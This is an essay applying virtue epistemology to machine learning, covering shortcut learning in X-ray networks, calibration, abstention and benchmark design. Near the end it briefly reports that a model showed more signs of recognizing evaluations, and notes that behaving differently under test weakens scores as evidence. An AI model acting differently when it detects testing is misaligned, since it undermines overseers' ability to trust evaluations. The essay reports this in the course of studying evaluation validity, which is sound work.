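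The two approaches also differ over attacks that don't happen. In an example by Christoph Kelp, Russell reads a working clock at 3:00, but a demon would have moved the hands if Russell had looked a minute later. Surely Russell knows the time. By the same reasoning, a correct report about an unaltered X-ray could be knowledge even at a clinic where someone was ready to tamper with the image. Vandenburgh's safety condition implies that the report isn't knowledge if the tampering was likely enough.

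Duncan Pritchard regards barn country as a counterexample to Sosa because he thinks Henry obviously doesn't know. Some virtue epistemologists reply that Henry's belief isn't apt. Pino, in *Competencia, Seguridad y Situación en el Fiabilismo de Virtudes*, argues that a separate safety condition is nearly trivial because the requirement of a suitable situation already includes it. If a district full of facades is an unsuitable situation for recognizing barns, Henry lacks the complete competence, like the driver in the hurricane.

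The look-alike case also depends on how we describe the system's task. Buhr, Jansen and Kiesling observe in *Manifesting One's Competences Successfully and Aptly* that whether a performance is apt depends heavily on how we describe it. If the system's task is to tell diseased lungs from healthy ones, its true report at the new hospital is apt. If its task is to tell pneumonia from other lung diseases, it never had the skill, even at the training hospital, where the look-alike disease rarely came up.

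The second description seems better for a medical system. Telling similar diseases apart is a large part of diagnosis, whereas learning to recognize barns isn't supposed to include learning to detect fake ones. So someone can accept that Henry knows and still deny that the system in the look-alike case does.

### Skill across normal conditions

Beddor and Pavese want to keep safety and also explain what knowledge has in common with skilled action. They define a performance's degree of skill as a proportion:

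skill = (close situations where a similar attempt succeeds) ÷ (close situations where the performer makes a similar attempt)

The proportion of close situations in which an attempt must succeed to count as skillful varies with the task. For hitting a home run in baseball, 8% might be enough. Knowledge is the extreme case, a belief that is true in every close situation.

A situation is close if its conditions are at least as normal for the task as the actual ones. "Normal" means roughly *fair*, as in a fair competition, rather than frequent or favorable. Suppose a guardian angel guides every basketball shot Marie takes. She always scores, but she has no skill, because she would miss in the fairer situations where no angel helps her.

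Beddor and Pavese distinguish *broad* skill, which they measure over all situations at least as normal as the actual one, from *normic* skill, which they measure only over fully normal situations. Wendy, Don and Norm have equal normic skill, but only Norm's shot shows a high degree of broad skill. Normic skill gives a believer justification, and maximal broad skill gives her knowledge. Unlike Sosa, they conclude that Henry doesn't know he is looking at a barn, because looking at a facade in that district would have been no more abnormal than looking at the real barn.

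This idea of fairness gives a plausible result in the scanner-mark case. A fair radiology exam wouldn't include a mark on the sick patients' images, so the network would do badly on it and therefore isn't skilled at diagnosing pneumonia. Beddor and Pavese allow for skill at narrower tasks. Archie, another of their archers, is mediocre in normal weather but excellent in a gale, so he is skilled at hitting the target in gales. Similarly, the network is skilled at diagnosing pneumonia in hospitals where the mark correlates with the disease. A hospital that buys it for general use would be wrong to call it skilled without that qualification.

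Their condition for knowledge may be too strict for statistical systems. In the figures for the look-alike case, about 6% of the system's positive reports were false even at the old hospital, and most of those were about patients without the look-alike disease. If nothing abnormal caused these errors, the system is wrong in some equally normal situations, so by their condition none of its positive reports is knowledge. Sosa only requires a competence to make success highly likely, so he can say the system knows in the lung case despite its occasional mistakes.

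### Using an old ability in a new place

An ability developed in one setting can be used in another if the features it responds to are still present. In the lung case, if the shadows remain clear enough in the new scanner's images, the network's success at the new hospital comes from the same competence as its success at the old one.

In the scanner-mark case, the mark is still linked to the disease at the new hospital only because the staff there happen to have a similar habit. So although the case also seems to pass this test, because the mark is there at both hospitals, the network is more like Don than like Norm. The change of hospital could have made its reports worthless, but the new staff's habit offset the change, as the second gust offset the first.

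If, however, both hospitals follow a national rule that sends the sickest patients to the marked scanner, the network's sensitivity to the mark might count as a competence, though one more like a competence for learning from other people. The staff have judged who is sickest, and the network takes their judgment from the mark. It might then know that the patient has pneumonia, as someone can know it from a doctor's note, without being able to recognize pneumonia. It would be no help with patients whom the staff had misjudged.

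### Deep learning as virtue epistemology

In his book *Thinking about Statistics* (2023), the philosopher Jun Otsuka matches schools of statistics with schools of epistemology, and machine learning with virtue epistemology. The comparison is natural because nobody can check a large network's answer by following its reasons step by step, so trust has to rest on what the network has learned to do. *Deep Learning and Knowledge* (2024) quotes his view that it is hard to deny that deep learning models have "some form of animal knowledge". He is less sure that they have, or will have, reflective knowledge.

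In an earlier article, *Why does statistics matter to philosophy?*, Otsuka (2021) discusses a network that correctly identified a panda but called it a gibbon after researchers added noise too faint for people to notice. He suggests that such networks may sort the world by patterns unlike ours, even if their answers have agreed with ours so far. If so, an apt answer might manifest a competence for detecting something that usually accompanies pandas, rather than for recognizing pandas.

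Lin (2024), in *Internalist Reliabilism in Statistics and Machine Learning*, accepts the match with virtue epistemology but thinks it hides what machine learning shares with classical statistics. Before engineers rely on a model, they need a good method for estimating how accurate it will be. Statisticians judge such methods by their reliability in every possible world compatible with the investigators' background assumptions, not just in the actual world. Lin calls this *internalist reliabilism* because investigators can apply the standard from their own point of view.

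Lin and Sosa could both be right, because Lin asks whether people are justified in using a method, while Sosa asks what makes a belief knowledge. Still, Lin's view shows how little the engineers' justification covers in unfamiliar conditions. If they assume that all cases come from one distribution, they can be fully justified in their estimate for the first hospital, but the network's success at a second hospital depends on the skill it actually acquired.

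### Shortcuts and skills in real systems

The best-known evidence of shortcuts in medical imaging comes from early in the Covid pandemic. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks to detect Covid in chest X-rays. The networks' AUC, a measure of ranking accuracy on which 0.5 is chance, was above 0.99 on new images from the same sources as the training data but below 0.8 on images from other hospitals.

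To find out why, the researchers mapped the pixels that most affected the networks' scores. They also used generative networks to turn images of one class into images resembling the other. The lungs mattered, but so did the edges of the image and the letters that radiographers add to mark the body's left or right side. The networks therefore relied partly on skill and partly on shortcuts, which explains why they did worse elsewhere but still better than chance. The study concerns small classifiers trained on hastily assembled data, so it doesn't show that all medical networks are like this.

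Language-style models can rely on shortcuts that are harder to see. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York. The models' directions were valid almost 100% of the time, but accuracy fell to 67% when the researchers closed 1% of the streets. The map they reconstructed from a model's answers contained nonexistent streets, some of which passed over others. Models trained on randomly chosen turns formed more accurate maps than those trained on efficient routes, perhaps because their training data covered more possible routes.

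The taxi models resemble someone who has memorized many good routes. She knows how to get from the station to the museum on an ordinary day, and that success is apt. When a street is closed, she can't use the same competence, because it depends on a familiar sequence of turns that is no longer available. If she then guesses a turn that happens to work, her success comes from luck.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gap between prediction and understanding. The researchers trained a model on simulated solar systems until it could predict the planets' positions very accurately, then trained it a little further to predict the forces on the planets. The model didn't use anything like Newton's law of gravity. The law that best fitted its answers was wrong and changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

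The model may still have known where the planets would be, just as an observer may know when a traffic light will change without understanding how it works. *Deep Learning and Knowledge* gives a similar example from Leibniz. Ancient peoples had seen day follow night within every 24 hours, but they would have been wrong to expect this near the poles. They were competent to predict it at home, but they knew less than an astronomer does about where such predictions would fail.

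Both of these studies concern models that the researchers trained from scratch on one kind of data, whereas Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues studied ordinary language models in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025). They reworded true and false statements without changing their meaning, for example by adding typing errors, and then tested how well probes could still tell true statements from false ones using the models' internal activations. They used four families of models, five sets of statements and three kinds of probe. The less the wording resembled the models' training text, the worse the probes did.

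This is evidence against a single, stable competence for recognizing truth in those models. It isn't conclusive, since a model may track the truth of an oddly worded statement in a way the probes don't detect. The same standard, applied strictly, would also disqualify many people. Mark Alfano has argued from psychological experiments that people's ways of forming beliefs are highly sensitive to trivial factors, such as mood, and so aren't virtues. One reply is that people can learn to notice and correct such influences. If people can have some competence despite their sensitivity to mood, a model's sensitivity to wording doesn't automatically rule out competence either. In both cases, the size of the effect on the kind of question at issue matters.

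Other systems' skills transfer fairly well to new conditions. The chest X-ray networks that Chapagai and colleagues tested in 2026 still ranked patients well at new hospitals, though the thresholds for their yes-or-no reports transferred badly. In Sosa's terms, the ranking is better evidence of a surviving competence than the reports are. The vision models that Gairola and colleagues tested in the same year did only modestly worse on unusual combinations of objects. They would probably have done much worse if they recognized objects only by the other objects that usually appear with them. These results cover image classifiers and models trained on captioned pictures, so they don't settle how a language model handles an unfamiliar argument.

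### Judging whether conditions are suitable

Sosa's higher grade, *reflective knowledge*, requires a second competence. In 2007 he expressed it by a formula, where K stands for animal knowledge and K⁺ for reflective knowledge:

K⁺(p) ↔ K(K(p))

Reflective knowledge that a patient has pneumonia also requires basic knowledge that this belief is apt. That takes some competence to judge one's own skill, shape and situation. Sosa later added an even higher grade, *knowing full well*, in which this assessment guides the belief about the patient instead of just accompanying it.

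In *The Virtue Epistemologists. Interview with Ernest Sosa* (2016), Sosa points out that competition archers have almost no choice about when to shoot. They can't wait until they are less tired or the light is better. By contrast, a hunter can let a difficult target go. Software that must print "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia" for every image is in the archer's position. If it could also print "unable to say", its choice of which cases to answer could be assessed too. Sosa holds that suspending judgment can itself manifest competence at recognizing that one isn't in a position to know.

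Engineers have built several abilities that resemble this one, including the ability to detect unfamiliar inputs. Li, Lu and colleagues argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) that many common detection methods measure something else, such as how uncertain a classifier is. For example, a network that separates cats from dogs may be very confident about a picture of an airplane if the airplane has a feature that distinguishes cats from dogs.

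Sosa's second competence requires the system to judge whether conditions are *suitable*, so even a perfect detector of unfamiliar images wouldn't amount to it. In the lung case, the detector would flag the new scanner even though the network's skill still works. In the look-alike case, it might flag nothing, because each image resembles one from the training hospital. In the scanner-mark case, a familiar mark could even make an image seem more normal.

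Calibration has a similar limit. A system is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers to which it assigns 80% confidence are true. In the look-alike case, a system that assigned 94% confidence to its positive reports would be well calibrated at the old hospital but badly overconfident at the new one, where only 41% of those reports were true. To correct this, it would need information about how common the other disease was, which the image doesn't contain.

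Language models can say how confident they are or decline to answer, but their training may discourage it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that a test that gives one point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise rewards guessing. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for an error. If q is the probability that an answer is right, the expected score for answering is

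q − (1 − q) · t/(1 − t),

which is positive only when q is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, an error costs three points, so a model that is 60% sure should decline.

OpenAI's published figures for SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, illustrate the difference. Its older o4-mini model declined to answer 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini, a model from 2025, declined 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. Of the questions they attempted, o4-mini got about 24% right and GPT-5-thinking-mini about 46%. The newer model therefore had some competence at telling which questions it could answer, though it was still wrong on more than half of those it tried.

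*AbstentionBench* (2025), by Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, tested 20 language models on 20 sets of questions, including ones with false premises or missing information. Larger models were hardly better at declining to answer such questions. Extra training in reasoning made models worse at it by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. So a model can be good at answering questions without being good at recognizing unanswerable ones, as we would expect from Sosa's two levels. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and the best current ones may do better.

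In *Epistemic Explanations* (2021), Sosa now argues that a performer can take many background conditions for granted without being negligent, and he grants Henry reflective knowledge as well as the basic kind. Ordinary drivers have no reason to suspect facades. A doctor may likewise assume that no look-alike disease is spreading, but that assumption becomes negligent once there is news of an outbreak. The X-ray network goes on producing the same reports, because its inputs don't include the news. An AI agent that can read hospital bulletins could in principle respond to the news as the doctor should.

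### Sharing the credit

A well-known weakness of the idea of success "because of" competence is that many things contribute to any success, and it is unclear how much has to come from the believer. In Jennifer Lackey's example, Morris arrives in Chicago, asks the first adult he meets for directions to the Sears Tower, and believes the perfect directions he gets. Morris seems to know where the tower is, but his belief is true mostly because of the stranger. Lackey adds that if people had innate knowledge, natural selection would deserve the credit for it. One could say the same about a trained network, whose engineers, training data and labelers explain most of what it gets right.

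Sosa replies that Morris deserves partial credit. A touchdown pass manifests the quarterback's own competence, but it manifests the team's more fully. Wayne Riggs argues that knowledge doesn't require praise, only that the true belief be attributable to the person. John Greco thinks several people can earn credit for the same success if their abilities are involved in the right way. In later work he treats knowledge from testimony as a joint achievement of speaker and hearer.

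According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lackey answers with a dilemma. A standard for credit high enough to exclude Gettier's Smith also excludes Morris, while one low enough to include Morris also includes Smith. Greco's appeal to abilities involved "in the right way" avoids the dilemma only if he can explain what the right way is, and his critics doubt that he has done so.

Part of the difficulty with trained systems disappears if we separate how a system got an ability from how it uses it. A coach may deserve credit for a sprinter's speed, but the sprinter still wins the race by running fast. Similarly, the engineers' work explains why the X-ray network responds to shadows in the lung, but the network's response to a shadow still produced the correct report.

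It remains unclear how to classify a success that depends on both competence and luck. Suppose a network reports pneumonia whenever its score is above 0.5. A patient's image scores 0.9, with a shadow in the lung and a mark in the corner. If the score would be 0.8 without the mark and 0.2 without the shadow, the report is true mainly because the network recognized the disease. If the figures were reversed, it would be true mainly because of the mark. If removing either one alone would lower the score to 0.45, the network needed both, and the theory gives no clear answer. J. Adam Carter's proposal that a success must be due to ability *more than* luck would help only if someone could say how to compare the two.

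## What an evaluation can show about knowledge

A standard test gives a network a point for each correct answer, whether the network responded to the shadow in the lung, the scanner's mark or both. A high score is therefore compatible with knowledge and with several kinds of luck. Other measurements can help distinguish between them.

### What a test score supports

Suppose the X-ray system correctly classifies 940 of 1,000 test images from the first hospital. By itself, this result shows only how the system did on those images. If they are a random sample of the hospital's images, the result is also good evidence that the system is right about 94% of the time there. A conclusion about the second hospital needs a further premise that the score doesn't support, such as that pneumonia looks the same in its images and that no look-alike disease is common there.

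How the engineers used the test also matters. Grote and colleagues warn that engineers can use a test set only once. If they compare twenty versions of a network on the same thousand images and keep the best one, its score will tend to be higher than its true accuracy, because it probably did best partly by luck. The statistical guarantee also holds only before anyone draws the sample. A particular sample may be unrepresentative, and engineers could not tell this from the score.

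### Whether reliability is enough

Philosophers disagree about whether evidence that a system is reliable is enough to justify users in believing its outputs. Durán, in *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*, argues that it is enough if it is the right kind of evidence. This dispute leaves open whether the system itself knows anything.

Durán's opponents want systems to be transparent. They might say that a user is justified in believing a flu diagnosis if a tool can show that the program based it on the patient's sneezing and headache. Durán thinks a user can be justified without seeing inside the program, as long as there are suitable *reliability indicators*. Some are technical, such as how engineers collected the data and maintain the code. Others concern the scientific theories the system implements and how researchers work with it. Others are social, such as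 whether scientists and the public accept the system after debating it. No single indicator guarantees reliability, and researchers may later abandon one they trust now.

Durán's main example is a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to tell "criminal" faces from "non-criminal" ones. They used about 1,850 ID photographs, 730 of which showed people convicted of or wanted for crimes. The network's AUC was 0.954. Durán takes this to mean that it classified about 95% of the faces correctly, but AUC measures ranking, so the share it classified correctly could be different. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network on random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as evidence that the original result wasn't due to overfitting.

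Durán denies that any of this justifies us in believing that someone is a criminal. He points out that Ptolemy's astronomy also made accurate predictions, though it was wrong about how the planets move. He doesn't think looking inside the network would help either, because that would explain how it sorts the photographs without giving us a reason to believe the result.

Durán seems right to call the network unreliable, but not because it makes many mistakes. The retraining result suggests that the two sets of photographs differ in some way. That result would have been the same if the difference lay in how people took the photographs, though Wu and Zhang tried to allow for lighting, angle and clothing. The network would be reliable if judged only by its correct outputs on similar photographs, but Durán counts outputs that have scientific value, for example because they fit accepted results.

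Durán deliberately leaves aside whether his indicators lead to truth, so his theory doesn't easily yield a theory of knowledge. In the look-alike case, a system could satisfy all his indicators, and the doctor still wouldn't know that her patient has pneumonia.

Grote and colleagues have a different worry, that computational reliabilism may take for granted what it is supposed to explain. A record of successful use and the trust of experts are good evidence only if the field already has sound standards for using such systems, and machine learning often disrupts those standards. For example, people disagree about how much weight judges should give to a program's estimate that a defendant will reoffend. The problem is more serious for new uses of AI than for established ones, where people have had time to learn which safeguards work.

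### What the word "knows" adds

Whether a system knows something can matter even when choosing between two equally accurate systems. "Reliable" describes a system's outputs as a group, while saying that the system knows this patient has pneumonia implies that this particular report is true, and not just by luck. No earlier test can establish that a future report will be true, but a test can provide evidence about whether the system's true reports come from an ability suited to the conditions. This affects what a doctor should do with those reports.

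Suppose that staff send the sickest patients to the marked scanner, and that a doctor who sees a marked image already thinks the chance of pneumonia is 50%. She can use one of two systems, both of which have reported pneumonia nine times as often for patients who had it as for patients who didn't. If her system examines the lung, and its errors have nothing to do with the choice of scanner, a positive report raises the chance to 90%. If her system only reads the mark, a positive report adds nothing to what she already knew, and the chance is still 50%. If she treated that report as independent evidence, she would wrongly raise her estimate to 90%.

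Saying that a system knows something also implies that people can stop checking it. Fierro and colleagues note that we tend to lose trust in people who don't seem to know basic facts. Using the word "knowledge" is therefore risky when the only evidence is a score, since users may trust the system in situations where nobody has tested it. Whether doctors make better decisions with a system than without it is a separate question, which Grote and colleagues say would ideally be answered by a randomized trial.

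### Testing the definitions of knowledge

Fierro and colleagues suggest ways to test whether a language model knows a proposition p under each of their five definitions of knowledge. All the tests assume that p is true.

| Definition | Proposed test | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| True belief | The model is confident of p and of what follows from p, and has low confidence in anything that conflicts with p | How the model came to believe p |
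| Justified true belief | The model is confident of p, and researchers can trace p to training text that states it or to sound reasoning | Gettier-style luck, and whether the reasoning produced the answer |
| Basic state | The model can state p | Any difference between knowing p and believing it |
| Intellectual virtue | Researchers trace p to a source, and show that the model can tell reliable sources from unreliable ones or that it used a text they know to be reliable | Whether the model believes p *because* the source is reliable |
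| Correct predictions | The model is probably right about p and about the relevant things that follow from it | How to decide what is relevant |

Fierro and colleagues advise against the basic-state test because it adds nothing to a test of belief. They present the other tests as practical suggestions that better methods may replace. In their demonstration with platypuses, they tested whether the model accepted what follows from being a mammal by asking only whether platypuses have hair or fur, and they say a real test would need many more questions. They also had the model choose the most likely next word at every step. Repeating a question would then normally produce the same answer, so the test couldn't show whether the model would sometimes have answered differently.

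The test for justification has another weakness. The researchers asked the model to explain step by step whether platypuses are mammals, and accepted the explanation because its steps were correct. But a model can give a correct explanation for an answer it reached some other way. To rule this out, researchers could change a step in the explanation and see whether the conclusion changes.

Fierro and colleagues mention a useful method for testing intellectual virtue. It comes from a study by Eden Biran and colleagues, who discarded any fact that a model could get right without an essential part of the question. The equivalent for the X-ray system would be to cover the lungs in the image. If the network still reports pneumonia, it didn't get its answer from the lungs.

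None of these tests varies the surroundings. Suppose a language model that can read X-rays replaced the system in the look-alike case. It might be confident of its diagnosis, hold no conflicting beliefs and give a sensible explanation that mentioned the shadow. It could do this equally well at either hospital, because the tests don't take into account how common the look-alike disease is. They mainly test whether a model has something like a justified belief, so a claim that it has knowledge needs other evidence too.

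### Stating where the claim applies

The first step is to say which conditions the claim covers. Grote and colleagues describe a definition of robustness that helps specify them: a system is robust if its performance stays fairly stable while something specific changes within stated limits. The limits depend on what we can reasonably expect in the circumstances, and the acceptable loss of accuracy depends on how serious the consequences of errors are.

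For the X-ray system, the claim might be that at least 90% of its pneumonia reports are true for adults at hospitals that use scanner A or B and see the look-alike disease in fewer than one patient in 200. A hospital can check whether it meets these conditions, and researchers can try to prove the claim wrong. The claim that the system "works on chest X-rays" is too vague for either.

Within the stated conditions, engineers should report accuracy separately for each group of patients, site, period and answer. An average can hide large differences between groups, as it did for programs that classified faces by gender. Positive and negative reports need separate figures because an outbreak of a look-alike disease can make many positive reports wrong while hardly affecting the accuracy of negative ones. Engineers should also evaluate the system's ranking of patients separately from its yes-or-no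 reports, since Chapagai and colleagues found that the ranking can stay accurate at a new hospital when the yes-or-no reports don't.

Separate scores for each group require much more data. If engineers divide 1,000 random cases equally among twenty groups, each group has only 50, and Hoeffding's inequality no longer gives a useful limit on the chance that a score is off by five percentage points or more. With 1,000 cases in every group, that chance is at most 1.3% for each group, but the chance that at least one of the twenty scores is that far off could still be as high as 27%. A table of scores for many small groups may therefore look thorough but provide little information about any of them.

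Normal functioning is easier to check. Staff can run a fixed set of test images through the system after each update. If the outputs change unexpectedly, something in the system has changed. This check would reveal a fault that turned every image upside down, as long as the test images went through the same software as the patients' images. It wouldn't reveal an outbreak of another disease, because the test images would stay the same.

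To detect an outbreak, staff have to follow up some of the system's current reports. In the earlier calculation, 94% of positive reports were true at the old hospital and 41% at the new one. Suppose staff give a laboratory test to ten randomly chosen patients with positive reports, and investigate if four or more of the reports are wrong. They would have about a 94% chance of noticing the problem at the new hospital and a 0.2% chance of a false alarm at the old one. This assumes that the laboratory test can distinguish the two diseases.

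### Asking again in a slightly different way

If a system's correct answer could easily have been wrong, the system should sometimes fail on the same question or a very similar one. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models for such failures, using 544 questions that people find easy, many of them with pictures. One question is how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form families of four, each built from one original question.

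The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, and given several tries, they could solve every family of variants. But they were consistently right, across repeated tries and the variants in a family, on an average of only 85.8% of families. The best of them reached 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between what a model could do given several tries and what it could do consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

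Part of this drop is arithmetic. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time. The lower figure is more useful as a rough estimate of how many questions a model answers safely, and it doesn't mean that the models are worse than their single-try scores suggest. A correct answer looks lucky if the model gets another version of the same question wrong, even if its overall accuracy is high. Getting every version right every time is some evidence that the correct answers are safe, at least against the kinds of changes the researchers tried.

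These scores don't measure how often the models fail on everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had failed it at least once in four tries. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with visual perception than with text. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports that leading models had improved significantly on the exam over the previous six months.

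Consistency doesn't rule out every kind of luck either. The network in the scanner-mark case would give the same report however often staff repeated the scan on the same machine. To expose that luck, researchers need to test the network on scans that have only the disease or only the mark.

### Changing the shortcut and keeping the answer

Engineers who suspect that a system relies on a shortcut can test this by changing the shortcut while keeping the right answer the same. For the X-ray system, they need images of sick and healthy lungs, each with and without the mark. The invented figures below show how often three networks might report pneumonia.

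| Image | Network that reads lungs | Network that reads marks | Network that uses both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick lung, mark | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Sick lung, no mark | 94% | 3% | 60% |
| Healthy lung, mark | 3% | 94% | 35% |
| Healthy lung, no mark | 2% | 2% | 2% |

If nearly all the ordinary test images are of the kinds in the first and last rows, the three networks get almost the same score. Testing them on the kinds in the middle rows shows how they differ. It also helps evaluators assess successes that come partly from competence and partly from luck. For example, if engineers remove the mark from the images of 100 sick patients, the network that uses both features goes from 95 correct reports to 60, so at least 35 of its 95 successes depended on the mark.

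Editing an image can itself make it unfamiliar. If the software leaves a smudge where the mark was, the network may be reacting to the smudge. Engineers can check this by editing an empty part of the image in the same way. They can also look for real patients whom staff sent to the "wrong" scanner, though these patients may differ in other ways.

The bigger limitation is that engineers can test only for the shortcuts they think of, and they may disagree about what counts as one. Grote and colleagues note that, outside textbook cases, it can be hard to tell whether relying on a correlation makes a model more or less robust. The table could show that a network uses the mark, but determining whether that is a mistake would require information about hospitals, such as whether a national rule governs the choice of scanner.

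### Which system the test measures

ARC-AGI-3 tests success in unfamiliar conditions more directly. It consists of turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of the games. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a report from ARC Prize, which runs the test, gives two scores for the model in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup, where it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. It scored 99.9% in a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, where the software also preserved its reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations.

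OpenAI's next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% in the standard setup and 100% in the adapted one, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Sosa's distinction between skill and shape fits this difference well. The skill is in the same weights in both setups, but in the standard one the model is in bad shape to play because it loses much of its reasoning after every move.

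One could object that an adapted setup gives the model unfair help. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports a sensible answer from François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize. He rules out setups designed for the benchmark or containing knowledge about its format, but allows general settings available to every customer if the company reports the settings and the cost. Such settings can have a very large effect. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% when the software discarded its reasoning after each action and 38.3% in OpenAI's own setup, which kept the reasoning.

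Anyone who claims that a model can do something should name the test setup as well as the model. If a company's software discards the model's reasoning, the company can't rely on a score of 100% from a setup that keeps the reasoning.

These results are strong evidence that a current model can succeed in conditions it hasn't met before. ARC Prize also found that GPT-6 Astra expressed the workings of each game as logical rules, invented a shorthand to keep track of them, and used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. We would expect this if it succeeded by working out the rules rather than by making lucky moves. But the ability may not extend to other unfamiliar tasks. Mowshowitz writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its users want.

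A test is itself an unusual condition. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's documentation, which reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did. If a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, its score is weaker evidence about how it behaves in ordinary use.

### Measuring whether a system notices

Engineers can test whether a system detects inputs it can't handle reliably by giving it a mix of familiar and unfamiliar inputs and letting it decline to answer. They should then compare the inputs it declines with those it would have got wrong, rather than count the unfamiliar inputs it detects.

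Suppose the X-ray system would answer correctly for 700 of 1,000 images from a new hospital. One version declines all 1,000 because the scanner is new. It makes no mistakes but is useless there. Another version declines 240 of the 300 images it would get wrong and 70 of the 700 it would get right. It answers the other 690 and gets 630 of them right, or 91%. The second version has some ability to judge its own competence, even if it is worse at recognizing a new scanner.

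Engineers should repeat this measurement for each kind of change. In an outbreak of a look-alike disease, follow-up tests on patients are a better safeguard than the system's caution.

### Conditions that nobody tested

Engineers can't test every condition, but on Vandenburgh's account of safety, an evaluation can still support a claim to knowledge. On this account, a possible error counts against knowledge only if it is likely enough where people use the system. Testers can therefore concentrate on the changes that are likely there. For a hospital, these might include a new scanner, an older group of patients or a bad flu season. They needn't include upside-down lung scans or hacked records, unless the hospital has reason to expect them.

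This is a good reply to the demand that a system succeed everywhere, but it concerns what knowledge requires and doesn't guarantee that testers can identify the likely changes. A new disease may already be so common before anyone has heard of it that a system's correct pneumonia report could easily have been wrong. The system would then lack knowledge even though its engineers had tested every change they could reasonably have foreseen. Conversely, a system may know things in conditions where nobody has yet gathered the evidence to show that it does.

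The reply is much weaker for general-purpose systems, because no single place or group of users determines which changes are likely. A language model may get a question about a chest X-ray, then one about a lease, then a request to repair a program in an unusual language. People bring it new tasks partly because it did well on old ones, so its success changes the inputs it receives. Some users also look for inputs that make it fail. Its developers can study past conversations, but those only sample what people asked before.

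Even if each kind of unusual request is rare, as developers might point out, it can still come up often. If a model answers 100 million questions a day, a kind of request that makes up one in a million of them comes up 100 times a day. However rare the request is, the person making it needs to know whether the model could easily have been wrong about a question like hers. The model's average accuracy on everyone else's questions may be almost no help in judging that.

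A hospital can partly avoid this problem by making a narrower claim. It can choose one version of a general-purpose model, fix its instructions and settings, and use it only to read chest X-rays from its own scanners. It can then test the model under the changes likely in that use, as it would for a specialized system, and repeat the tests when the company updates the model. The results would be evidence about the model's X-ray reports at that hospital, but not about whether the same model knows what is causing a cough when a patient asks it at home.
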